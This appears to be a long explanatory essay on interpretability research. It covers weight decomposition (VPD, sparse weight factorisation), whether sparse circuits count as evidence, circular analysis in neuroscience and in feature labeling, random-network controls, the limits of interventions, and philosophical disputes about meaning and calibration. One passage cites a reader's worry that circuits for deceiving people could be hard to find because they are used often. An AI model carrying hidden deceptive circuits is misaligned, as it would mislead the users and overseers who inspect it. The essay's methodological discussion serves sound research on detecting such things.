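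Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and about 10,000 were in use, with an average of 205 per token. Keeping only the pieces with some importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. In the attention layers, which transcoders don't decompose, the pieces usually spanned several heads. For example, one pair directed attention to recent tokens in several heads.

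Their comparison with transcoders shows a risk of training all the parts together. The researchers trained one group of transcoders to match the model's output while each layer received the errors of the layers before it. These transcoders raised the loss by as little as 0.32 in that setting, but by 1.6 to 2.2 when given the model's original activations, which should have been easier. They had apparently learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of reproducing what each layer computes. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting.

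VPD also used about the same number of pieces, between 6,500 and 7,000, when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight. Transcoders used almost all the extra features available.

But the decomposition isn't fully robust. After 20 steps of searching, the adversary could produce a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 160 steps it reached 25, where the output was completely different. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is the right goal. If 1,000 unused pieces each raise or lower the output by 0.01 at random, their effects mostly cancel. An adversary that removes only the pieces that lower it leaves a total effect of about 5, even though no single piece matters. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

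VPD is also less reproducible than ordinary transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared separate VPD runs, the average similarity of the closest read or write directions was about 0.5. The figure was 0.81 for transcoders trained to reconstruct one layer's output, but only 0.44 for transcoders trained to match the model's final output. End-to-end SAEs showed the same pattern, so the objective seems to matter more than whether a method decomposes activations or weights, since many different descriptions can fit the same outputs. VPD also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders.

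A reader of the Alignment Forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* questioned the assumption that important pieces are rarely needed. Circuits for deceiving people or steering a story towards a goal might be useful on many tokens, especially after a model's later training. A penalty on frequent use could make those circuits hard to find intact.

Sparse weight decomposition, the method of Yan and colleagues, takes much less computation. It approximates a weight matrix W as AB, where A and B are both mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a path that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. The method updates A with B fixed, then B with A fixed, much as we did with the two layers. Finding the best factorization is NP-hard, so the method may return a worse one.

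In tests that replaced one matrix at a time, it matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of their data. Its circuits also generally needed fewer edges for the same performance, in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. But these edges connect to the coordinates of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary in an ordinary model. Having few of them makes a circuit convenient to work with, but it is weak evidence that the circuit's nodes are the network's own features.

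### When a sparse circuit counts as evidence

A search that rewards sparse circuits will tend to find them. Researchers who choose features because they make circuits sparse can't cite that sparsity as evidence for the features without first knowing how sparse the result would have been if the network had learned nothing.

Farnik and colleagues estimated this by applying their method to transformers with random weights. The connections were much sparser in trained models, and the connection penalty also made a larger difference there. Some of the sparsity therefore reflects structure the models learned. But the comparison doesn't identify the features, because a different pair of dictionaries might show the same contrast in sparsity between trained and random models.

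The size of a circuit can also depend on how the search is run. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces their model needed to close the bracket in "< u, v". When they turned the unneeded pieces down to their importance values, a circuit of 14 pieces gave the right answer, but it failed completely once an adversary could restore some of the missing pieces. A search that included the adversary found a far more intricate circuit.

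Better evidence comes from results that the search didn't reward. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to predict errors on long lists. Similarly capable dense models, trained without a sparsity penalty, also made these errors. This suggests the circuit captured something about how such models count brackets, rather than only a side effect of sparse training.

Edits can provide similar evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and changed its write direction to promote the letter "o". The model then began to complete emoticons as surprised faces, with limited effects on other text. The researchers admit to choosing a favourable example, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave better results. Fine-tuning on 10 examples affected the surrounding text less than their edit did, but affected the rest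 of the data more. In a related experiment, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* reports that changing a single scaling factor can destroy a 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German text.

### Animals and attributes

So far, we have assumed that a layer has one best set of features and that the difficulty is finding it. Lucius Bushnaq, a lead author of the work on parameter decomposition, has given an example in which no single set suits the whole layer.

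Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions. The dimensions correspond to attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal is a particular combination of them. Some circuits look up facts about one animal, such as where elephants live. Others apply a rule about one attribute, such as that furry animals can cause allergies. The size attribute may also be useful for things other than animals, such as houses or economies.

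With only two attributes, a bear might have the activations (0.6, 0.8), meaning 0.6 for size and 0.8 for furriness. We could also write this as 1 times the "bear" direction. Each description is complete, so adding them together would double the activations to (1.2, 1.6). We could include both at half strength, but then a circuit that reads the bear direction would receive half its input from the bear node and half from the attribute nodes.

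Now suppose that the full model has one circuit for each animal and one for each attribute. The number of edges into these 1,050 circuits depends on the nodes we choose:

| Nodes | Edges into an animal circuit | Edges into an attribute circuit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 attributes | 50 | 1 | 50,050 |
| 1,000 animals | 1 | 1,000 | 51,000 |
| Both at half strength | 51 | 1,001 | 101,050 |
| A separate direction for each circuit | 1 | 1 | 1,050 |

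Using attributes as nodes makes the allergy rule easy to read but the facts about elephants hard to read, and using animals as nodes does the reverse. A method that looks for a single dictionary per layer can't reach 1,050 edges, however well it optimises its objective.

Critics of the example reply that the attributes are the real features and that "elephant" is just shorthand for a common combination of them. This model couldn't tell an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes, so it seems to have no separate concept of an elephant. Bushnaq accepts that the model can't separate an animal from its attributes, but points out that some circuits still respond to the elephant direction in particular. We could also describe any network completely by its neurons, but that wouldn't make neurons the best units for understanding it. I find this persuasive as an argument about circuits,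 though we don't know how often real models work this way.

The critics also raise a more practical problem. If further training adds a new attribute, such as an animal's Scrabble score, new circuits might read an elephant direction that includes the score, while older circuits continue to read the old direction. Labeling both directions "elephant" would hide the difference. Bushnaq agrees, and thinks a good method should show two related features here, since ordinary models could develop the same mismatch.

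### Deriving features from circuits

Bushnaq proposes looking for the circuits first. Researchers would split the weights into simple circuits, then define features as the directions these circuits read from and write to. This is a practical version of the first section's idea that circuits are primary, and it removes the definitional circularity in the same way.

Rank-one pieces suit this approach because they have to add up to the weights, not to the activations. One piece can read the elephant direction and another the size direction, even though the two directions overlap and aren't part of the same dictionary. The sparsity penalty should also favour the right directions, because if we split the piece for a fact about elephants into 50 pieces that each read one attribute, the model would need up to 50 pieces for that fact instead of one.

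But the search still depends on assumptions about features. A rank-one piece reads only one direction, so a circuit that uses a two-dimensional position, for example, has to be split into several pieces and put back together. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces but seldom used it in their analysis. They also say they lack a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is. They count the pieces in use as a substitute, and a different substitute could lead to different circuits and therefore different features.

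A circuit also includes the interactions between its pieces through the network's nonlinear functions, which a list of pieces leaves out. Bushnaq and colleagues mostly describe these interactions with attribution graphs. These graphs estimate how strongly one piece influences another but don't give the rule that connects them, so we couldn't use one to compute the output without the original model.

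We also can't tell from the weights alone what a feature represents. The same weights could separate cats from dogs in one network and harmless requests from dangerous ones in another, if the inputs had the same numerical form. To label the pieces, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model examples of text where each piece was important, along with the tokens most associated with it. We can use circuits to find which directions need labels, but we still need the inputs and outputs to label them.

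## Testing a feature on evidence that did not identify it

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at inputs that activate it. They can't fairly test the label on those same inputs, because they wrote it to fit them. Neuroscientists call this mistake circular analysis, or double dipping. It means using the same data to decide what to test and to carry out the test. All measurements contain noise, so the decision partly depends on noise, and that noise will look like an effect in a test on the same data.

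*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with biological neurons. Researchers measure how fast a group of neurons fires before and after some manipulation and find no overall change. They then split the neurons by their activity beforehand and find that the quiet ones became more active. Suppose every neuron always fires 10 times a second, but each measurement is too high or too low by 2 at random. The neurons that measured 8 the first time will average 10 the second time, and so will those that measured 12. Splitting the neurons therefore produces an apparent increase in one group and an apparent decrease in the other, even though no neuron's firing rate changed.

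### Brain patterns found in random numbers

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) showed how large the distortion can be. People in a brain scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. From a brain region involved in vision, the researchers kept only the voxels (small blocks of tissue) whose activity differed between at least two conditions. They then split the data in half, learned the typical pattern for each condition from one half, and used those patterns to identify the conditions in the other. They identified both the kind of object and the person's task with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

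They got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. Splitting the data hadn't helped because they had used both halves to choose the voxels, which favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree across the halves. When they chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so double dipping had produced that effect. Accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75%, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

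Strict statistical thresholds don't prevent this. In a simulation, the researchers made a region equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region correctly by comparing A with D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, whereas a valid test would give about 5.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They didn't conclude that all 57 were wrong, since a paper's main claim might not depend on the faulty analysis. Statisticians had warned about the practice for decades. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces the concern back to the 1940s and quotes a 1992 description of the practice as "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

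### Labels that fit their own examples

Korznikov and colleagues used a common procedure for scoring the labels of SAE features. A language model reads up to 15 of the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A second model uses the description to judge which of 100 texts activate the feature. Half of the texts activate it, to varying degrees, and the other half are random texts that don't. The score is the share of correct judgments.

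Testing a label on the same 15 texts would be plain double dipping. Suppose the feature is pure noise, and the first model considers 1,000 descriptions, each of which fits 20% of all texts. The chance that a given description fits at least 8 of 15 random texts is about 0.4%, so we would expect about four of the 1,000 to do so by luck. Any of them would look like a reasonable label, but would fit only about three of 15 new texts.

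New texts solve this problem but can leave another if they resemble the old ones too closely. In one network, a feature's strongest examples all contained the word "small", and the language model described it as responding to adjectives of size. If the feature responds only to "small", this label is too broad but would still score well, because every text that activates the feature contains an adjective of size and few random texts do. If only 2 of the 50 random texts contained a word such as "large", the label would score 98%. A better test would deliberately include texts with "large" and "tiny", for which the two possible labels lead to different predictions.

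Even a perfect score would only show that the label predicts when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues point out that this doesn't confirm the feature's causal role, which also depends on its decoder.

Passing a test should raise our confidence in a label more when a wrong label would have been unlikely to pass. Suppose half of all labels are right, and 90% of the right ones pass. If 80% of the wrong ones also pass, a pass raises the probability that a label is right only from 50% to 53%. If 10% of the wrong ones pass, it raises the probability to 90%. To estimate how often wrong labels pass, researchers need cases in which they already know that an impressive explanation would be a mistake.

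### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights is such a case, because it has learned nothing about language. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random ones: models before training, models with every weight replaced by noise of a similar size, and models that kept their trained embeddings but had random weights elsewhere.

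The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model label them. To score the labels, they highlighted words in texts and asked the model whether the highlighting matched the words that activated the feature. The scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings, particularly for the larger models. As a further control, they gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance.

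The labels for random models were not necessarily wrong. A random network still turns each word into its own list of numbers, and an SAE can find a direction for that word. In one untrained model, for example, a feature was active on "trainers", whether the word referred to tennis coaches, sports shoes or training equipment. Someone could label this feature accurately, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to recognise trainers or that it used the feature for anything.

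A different measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if those features respond to meaning or context, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few words. The researchers therefore claim only that average label scores are a poor way to detect what SAEs learn from training, not that SAEs learn nothing from it.

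Their results also vary with the size and kind of model. Label scores did distinguish trained from random models in earlier work on one-layer transformers, and to some extent in the smallest Pythia models. Other researchers found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. This may be because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to any single input token.

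Korznikov and colleagues kept the model trained and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The labels for these SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

The restricted SAEs did about as well as the ordinary ones on a test that used interventions, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. The researchers took a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country to Japan but leaves other facts unchanged, such as the language people speak in Paris. The researchers used training to choose which of the 73,728 features to swap, and this can apparently produce a successful edit from directions that mean little individually. A successful intervention on a group of features is therefore weak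 evidence for any one of them.

This control is less random than it sounds, though, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a learned component of 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. That is still high for random directions, but the drop shows that learning them makes a difference.

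### Dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that problems like these affect most interpretability methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. With 100,000 voxels and a significance threshold of 0.001, about 100 will pass by chance.

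The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many random versions of the network. If we use B random networks, the probability of a result at least this good by chance is at most about

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four do, it is 5/101, or about 0.05.

*Dead Salmons* applies this test to probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews with accuracy well above guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than the random versions only in the middle layers.

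In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A probe on the embeddings of Pythia-160M explained about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and probes on the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than probes on the random ones. The embeddings therefore already contained some geographic information, which the later trained layers preserved or improved.

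Using a random network with trained embeddings as the control tests what the later layers add, while using one with random embeddings tests what the whole model has learned. A layer that does no better than a random network may still contain the information. Much of the information about parts of speech, for example, is in the words themselves and survives random layers, and a trained network could still use it.

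*Dead Salmons* also replies to several objections. Some researchers think better methods will solve these problems without new statistics, but most improvements so far, such as limiting how complex a probe can be, are in effect statistical remedies. Others would judge an explanation by its practical usefulness, but a test of usefulness also needs a baseline, because a random network might pass it too. The proposal doesn't apply to exploratory work, where researchers can use any data to look for hypotheses as long as they test them on different data.

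Comparing a network with random ones can show that it has learned something, but not that a particular label is right. For example, if a feature detects plurals in general, the label "professions in the news" is too narrow, but it could still do far better than any label for a random network.

### Networks whose algorithm is known

To check individual features, researchers need a network for which they already know the right answer. They can get one by writing an algorithm and setting the weights to carry it out. For example, someone could build the earlier network that reads colour and shape separately. If an SAE then finds features for whole objects, we know it has missed the variables the network uses, however well its labels score. This knowledge comes from the construction of the network, so it doesn't depend on any other feature's label. (The handwritten curve detectors are a network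 of this kind, though their makers used them to test an explanation of InceptionV1.)

Korznikov and colleagues planted known features in artificial activations, but this was only a partial test. The activations didn't come from a network, so the experiment couldn't test whether an SAE finds the directions that later layers use.

The difficulty of the test also matters. Heap and colleagues planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and SAEs recovered them almost perfectly. Korznikov's group packed far more features into fewer dimensions, and most of their SAEs failed. Even in the easier experiment, the SAEs succeeded only within a certain range of sparsity penalties. Heap and colleagues could find this range by comparing the results with the planted features, which isn't possible for a real network.

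A network written by hand may also be tidier than a trained one, with less overlap between features and fewer accidental connections. A method that fails on a simple known network deserves less trust, but one that succeeds there might still fail on a language model.

### What activations cannot tell us about interventions

Researchers studying a real language model often begin by searching thousands of features for ones associated with some behaviour. Many associations will arise by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) limits these with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features. Each copy has the same statistical relations to the other features as the original, but no connection of its own to the behaviour. The method accepts a feature only if its association with the behaviour is clearly stronger than its copy's. In one analysis it accepted 129 features,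 of which at most 10% should be false discoveries on average.

This method accounts for chance associations, but a genuine association still doesn't show that changing the feature will change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observed activations and outputs do not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention.

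For example, suppose two neurons always have the same activation, so the network only produces pairs such as (1, 1) and (3, 3). In one version of the network the output copies the first neuron, and in another it copies the second. On every normal input, the two versions have the same activations and outputs, and the first neuron predicts the output perfectly. But if we raise the first neuron by 1 and leave the second alone, the output rises by 1 in one version and stays the same in the other. We could not predict which would happen from any amount of data on normal inputs.

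The general proof works the same way. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction they never vary in on their own, we can change how the later layers respond to that direction without affecting any normal output. The observations are then compatible with the intervention having an effect of any size, positive or negative. In the researchers' experiments, each comparison involved at most 11 prompts, and nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the variation in activations across those prompts.

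For a real network, the later layers' weights supply the missing information. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. To estimate the effect of an edit, the researchers calculate

α = E[Δ · ∇F]

where Δ is the change in the activations, ∇F is the gradient of the output, and E is the average over prompts. If an edit lowers an activation by 2 and the output rises by 0.1 for each unit of that activation, the estimate is −0.2. This calculation takes the whole downstream circuit into account but uses no labels for the features in it, so it avoids the evidential circularity.

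Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with predictions from linear probes. They used four language models, each with one SAE, and eleven tasks, including arithmetic and questions about capital cities. They switched off one feature at a time and checked whether each method had correctly predicted a rise or fall in the probability of the right answer.

| Model | Gradient predicts the right direction | Probe predicts the right direction |
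|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probes did worse than chance partly because of how the researchers scored them. The probes read only the last position in the prompt, so they predict no effect for a feature that is active only at earlier positions, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Another experiment allows a fairer comparison because the researchers amplified or suppressed features at the last position. When they changed a feature by as much as its highest normal activation, the gradient predicted the right direction of the effect for 95% to 98% of features and the probe for 65% to 83%. The probes also greatly overestimated the size of the effects. For a typical feature, the gradient estimate was 3% to 5% as large as the probe's.

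Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature ranked first for this task by an importance score based on observations barely changed the probability, but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

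They also avoided double dipping when comparing ways of selecting features, by selecting up to ten features per task on one set of prompts and switching them off on another. In every combination of model and task, features selected by gradient had larger effects than those selected by correlation or by the probe. The gradient also did better on average than the more elaborate importance score in three of the four models.

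### Predictions that could fail

The size of a feature's effect doesn't show whether its label is right. To test the label, a researcher needs to use it to predict something specific, ideally before seeing the result. The experiment on the two features for "green" tested such a prediction, that a feature for hex codes would matter for a question about hex codes. Setting criteria in advance also makes it harder to count any outcome as a success. Guo and colleagues set several criteria before running their tests, and one was not met. They had expected interactions between features to explain most of the error when they switched off a whole group, but this was true in only one of the four models.

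Editing the weights can be an even stricter test, because a weight affects every input and not just the prompt under study. Suppose a researcher thinks that a connection between two features makes verbs plural. The researcher would then predict that removing the connection changes verbs in sentences that weren't used to find it and leaves unrelated text unchanged, and either prediction could turn out to be wrong.

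A second method can also provide independent evidence, but only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Suppose two methods are each wrong about 20% of features. Both will be wrong about the same feature only 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always make the same errors, in which case the second method adds nothing. Two SAEs with different random seeds will make nearly the same errors when the sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". A method that decomposes the weights doesn't fit the activations at all, so its agreement would be stronger evidence, although many such methods also favour sparse descriptions.

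### The limits of interventions

An intervention can push a network into a state that no normal input produces. Suppose the directions for two features overlap slightly, so that each unit of feature A adds 0.1 to feature B's input. B activates only when its input exceeds 1. At a normal activation of 5, A adds 0.5 and B stays inactive. If a researcher raises A to 50, A adds 5 and B activates strongly. The output may then change because of B, and the researcher will attribute the change to A.

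Results for real features also become less predictable as the edits get larger. When Guo and colleagues used a step as large as a feature's highest normal activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of the features they had selected by importance score. With a step five times as large, that share rose to between 65% and 74%.

In the example of the two identical neurons, any edit that keeps them equal changes both at once, so it can't show which one the output depends on. To find out, we have to make them differ, which puts the network in a state that normal inputs never produce. A researcher can reduce this problem by keeping the edit small or copying the new value from another real input, but some doubt will remain about whether the result describes normal behaviour.

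Other components can also compensate for an intervention. Suppose an output equals the larger of two activations, and both are 1. Switching off either one leaves the output at 1, so each appears irrelevant, but switching off both reduces it to 0. Researchers have found such compensation in language models and call it the hydra effect. A feature can therefore contribute to normal behaviour even if removing it has no effect. Testing features in groups can reveal such contributions, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. For 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

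Finally, a real effect is usually compatible with several roles for the feature. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations makes the model refuse more often, we know that those activations affect refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they are the model's main mechanism for refusing or that changing them would have the same effect on new kinds of harmful request.

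The feature that ranked 23rd in the example about Turkey raises the same question. Switching it off made "Turkish" more likely, so it normally makes that answer less likely. It might promote the names of other languages, promote a different continuation such as "several languages", or even suppress "Turkish" in particular. Other prompts could help distinguish these explanations. If the feature suppresses only "Turkish", switching it off shouldn't make "Portuguese" more likely after "In Brazil, people commonly speak". If it promotes vaguer continuations, switching it off should make both "Turkish" and "Portuguese" more likely after their respective prompts.

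## Earlier disputes about circular explanation and meaning

Several roles can explain the same effect, so researchers often choose one by reasoning backwards from what a network did. Suppose a model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and someone infers that it must have represented Texas. If they then explain the answer by saying that the model represented Texas, they are using the answer as evidence for its own explanation. Philosophers and historians of science argued about this kind of circularity long before anyone looked for features in neural networks. Only some of their answers apply to networks, because others depend on circumstances that networks don't share.

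### Explanations that rest on what they explain

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Carl Hempel called an explanation self-evidencing if the event it explains is an indispensable part of the only evidence for one of its premises. For example, an astronomer may explain dark lines at certain wavelengths in a star's light by saying that the star's atmosphere contains elements, such as hydrogen and calcium, that absorb light at those wavelengths. The lines may be the only evidence that the star contains these elements.

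Hempel denies that it is circular to explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by the elements in the star when the lines are our evidence for those elements. For Hempel, an explanation is an argument from particular facts and general laws to the event in question. The premises are that the star contains certain elements and that these elements absorb certain wavelengths. The dark lines are evidence for the first premise, but they aren't a premise themselves. The same argument would be circular if we used it to prove that the lines exist, because they are our only reason to believe the first premise. But someone who asks why the lines are there already accepts that they exist, so the explanation doesn't need to prove it.

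The explanation can still be weak if other causes could have produced the same lines, but it is strong if well-established theory implies that the lines appear only when those elements are present.

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". This explanation is almost certainly true but adds hardly anything to what we knew, because having a dormitive virtue simply means having the power to make people sleep. The claim that a star contains hydrogen, by contrast, goes far beyond the spectral lines that first suggested it. It implies that other hydrogen lines should appear in the star's spectrum, and that hydrogen in a laboratory should absorb the same wavelengths.

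Some explanations fall in between. Most people who receive strong ultraviolet radiation don't develop skin cancer, so exposure alone doesn't explain why one person did. Hempel suggests adding that this person was radiation-sensitive, even if the only available test for this is whether someone develops cancer after exposure. This sounds like a dormitive virtue, but Hempel points out that researchers might find an independent test that identifies sensitive people before any exposure. Until then, "radiation-sensitive" is a placeholder for a mechanism that nobody has described.

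Many feature labels are placeholders of this kind. Smith, who proposed that a feature's meaning is its use, asks how much we learn from being told that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature". We learn that the network represents Arabic along a single direction, which it might not have done, but we don't learn how it recognises the language. The feature might detect only the letters, or it might respond to vocabulary and grammar. A letter detector would be active for Persian, which uses a version of the Arabic alphabet, and inactive for Arabic written in Latin letters. A feature that responded only to vocabulary and grammar would do the reverse. To explain how the network recognises Arabic, we would have to trace the feature's inputs to see what it responds to.

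Astronomers have one advantage over interpretability researchers, which is that they can study hydrogen in a laboratory before looking for it in a star. The nearest equivalent for features is a network whose algorithm someone has written by hand, and there are few of those. In another respect, interpretability researchers are better off. Hempel discusses a bridge that collapses because of metal fatigue. Engineers may find signs of fatigue, but only the collapse shows that it was severe enough to bring the bridge down. In a network, we can read a feature's activation before the output appears, switch the feature off and run the same input again. An explanation of a network's behaviour therefore seldom has to remain self-evidencing. (Double dipping is a different fault, because it presents the data that suggested a hypothesis as a test of it.)

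### Concepts as positions in activation space

Even if an Arabic feature passes every test, we can ask what makes it represent Arabic and not something that usually accompanies it. Philosophers call an answer to this question a theory of content. Williams and colleagues ask, for example, what makes a representation of cats represent cats and not cat-shaped things.

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a network's activation space, and that two concepts are similar in meaning if they are close together. He illustrated this with a space of faces, in which each dimension measures a property that affects how similar two faces look, such as nose width. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, point out that whether closeness reflects similarity depends on the choice of dimensions. If we replaced nose width with the person's weight, closeness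 would no longer predict which faces look alike.

In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised the central objection to comparing meanings by their positions in a space. We can compare the positions of two concepts only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings. We therefore already need to know when two meanings are the same before we can compare them this way.

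Explaining meaning by position can also be circular within a single space. Suppose that "apple" gets part of its meaning from its position near the red end of a colour dimension. The colour dimension then can't get its meaning from having apples near one end. We could place "colour" in a second space with dimensions of its own, but those would need meanings too. In Fodor and Lepore's reading of his later work, Churchland solves this by having causes in the world give the dimensions their meanings, so that a dimension represents red because red things affect it. They ask why "dog" can't get its meaning from dogs in the same way. If it can, its position in the space no longer determines what it means.

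Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can compare the activation spaces of two networks without knowing what their dimensions mean. We show both networks the same m stimuli and record the activations. For each network, we calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of stimuli, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances. We then calculate the correlation between the two lists.

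Suppose network X has two neurons and network Y has three:

| Stimulus | Activations in X | Activations in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 4) |
| Orange | (3, 0) | (1, 2, 6) |
| Blue | (0, 6) | (4, 2, 0) |

In both networks, the distance is 3 between red and orange, 6 between red and blue, and about 6.7 between orange and blue. The correlation is therefore 1, even though the networks have different numbers of neurons. It would still be 1 if we doubled all the activations in Y.

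Laakso and Cottrell tested the method by training small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave different networks different "senses" by encoding the samples in four ways. The first encoding listed the intensity of light at 12 wavelengths. The second gave the same intensities in binary, and the third represented each intensity as a smooth bump of activity over five units. The fourth gave only the sample's number in the list, which carried some information because the list was in order of colour. They trained five networks for each encoding, all with three neurons in the middle layer.

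| Encodings compared | Correlation between inputs | Correlation between middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Intensities and smooth bumps | Nearly 1 | Above 0.8 |
| Binary and either of those | About 0.6 | Above 0.8 |
| Number in the list and any other | Close to 0 | Somewhat lower |

Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of neurons in the middle layer from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Among the others, those with the same encoding but different numbers of neurons had an average correlation of 0.93. But the correlation between networks that received light intensities and those that received list numbers was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell think was likely due to shorter training. The experiments therefore support the claim about different numbers of neurons better than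 the claim about different senses.

All the networks also learned the same five categories. Any two networks that place samples of the same colour close together and separate the five groups will have broadly similar patterns of distances, so some of the agreement comes from the labels that the researchers supplied during training. Laakso and Cottrell partly acknowledge this by saying that individuals who agree on the categories form similar representations.

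Churchland welcomed the method as a decisive answer, but Fodor and Lepore thought it answered a different question. The dimensions of an activation space are neurons, while the dimensions of Churchland's space of faces are properties such as nose width. The method may show that two creatures with different numbers of neurons are in similar brain states. To conclude that the creatures mean the same thing, we would still need an argument that similar brain states have similar meanings.

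Fodor and Lepore illustrate the gap with two people's concepts of a rock. Both people place rocks in the same position for hardness, colour and weight, but the second person's space also has a dimension for how alive things are, and that person thinks rocks are quite lively. Their concepts seem different, even though the first person's whole space fits inside the second's. This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that we compare spaces by fitting one inside the other. It is a weaker objection to comparing spaces by correlating their distances, because lively rocks would be closer to animals and further from bricks in the second person's space. The measure would detect this if the stimuli included animals and bricks.

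A more basic limitation for identifying features is that the measure ignores rotations, so it can't show which directions a network uses. In the example, X has a neuron that is active only for orange and Y doesn't, yet the correlation is 1. Two networks can also have identical distances while representing different properties. If every red object in the data is round and every blue one is square, for example, one network could represent only colour and the other only shape. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences from this kind of comparison may explain some of the contradictory findings about how closely artificial networks resemble primate vision.

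The dispute resembles the one over defining features by their relations alone, where Carnap, Lewis and Newman also had to decide what to hold fixed. Laakso and Cottrell hold the stimuli fixed by labeling each point with the stimulus that produced it. Without those labels, they would have two sets of points but no pairs to compare.

The comparison with features is weaker in one respect, because philosophers and interpretability researchers need different things from a theory. Fodor and Lepore want an account of meaning that explains how people with different beliefs can share a concept, and how the meaning of a sentence depends on its words. An interpretability researcher usually wants to explain one network. If a feature gets its content from its causes and effects, and its position adds nothing, Churchland's theory has a serious problem, but the researcher can still measure those causes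 and effects.

### Calibrating the first thermometers

Researchers who measure features also face a problem that the first thermometer makers had. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands by the same amount with every degree. To check this, we would have to measure mercury's expansion at several known temperatures, which requires an accurate thermometer. Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) examines how scientists tested thermometers without circular reasoning.

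The problem was a practical one, because thermometers containing different liquids disagreed. The lecture notes in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* reproduce some of the figures in Chang's book:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers set those marks at the freezing and boiling points of water, but they can differ by more than 20 degrees in between. The two fixed points don't determine the readings between them, just as a network's inputs and outputs don't determine the features between them.

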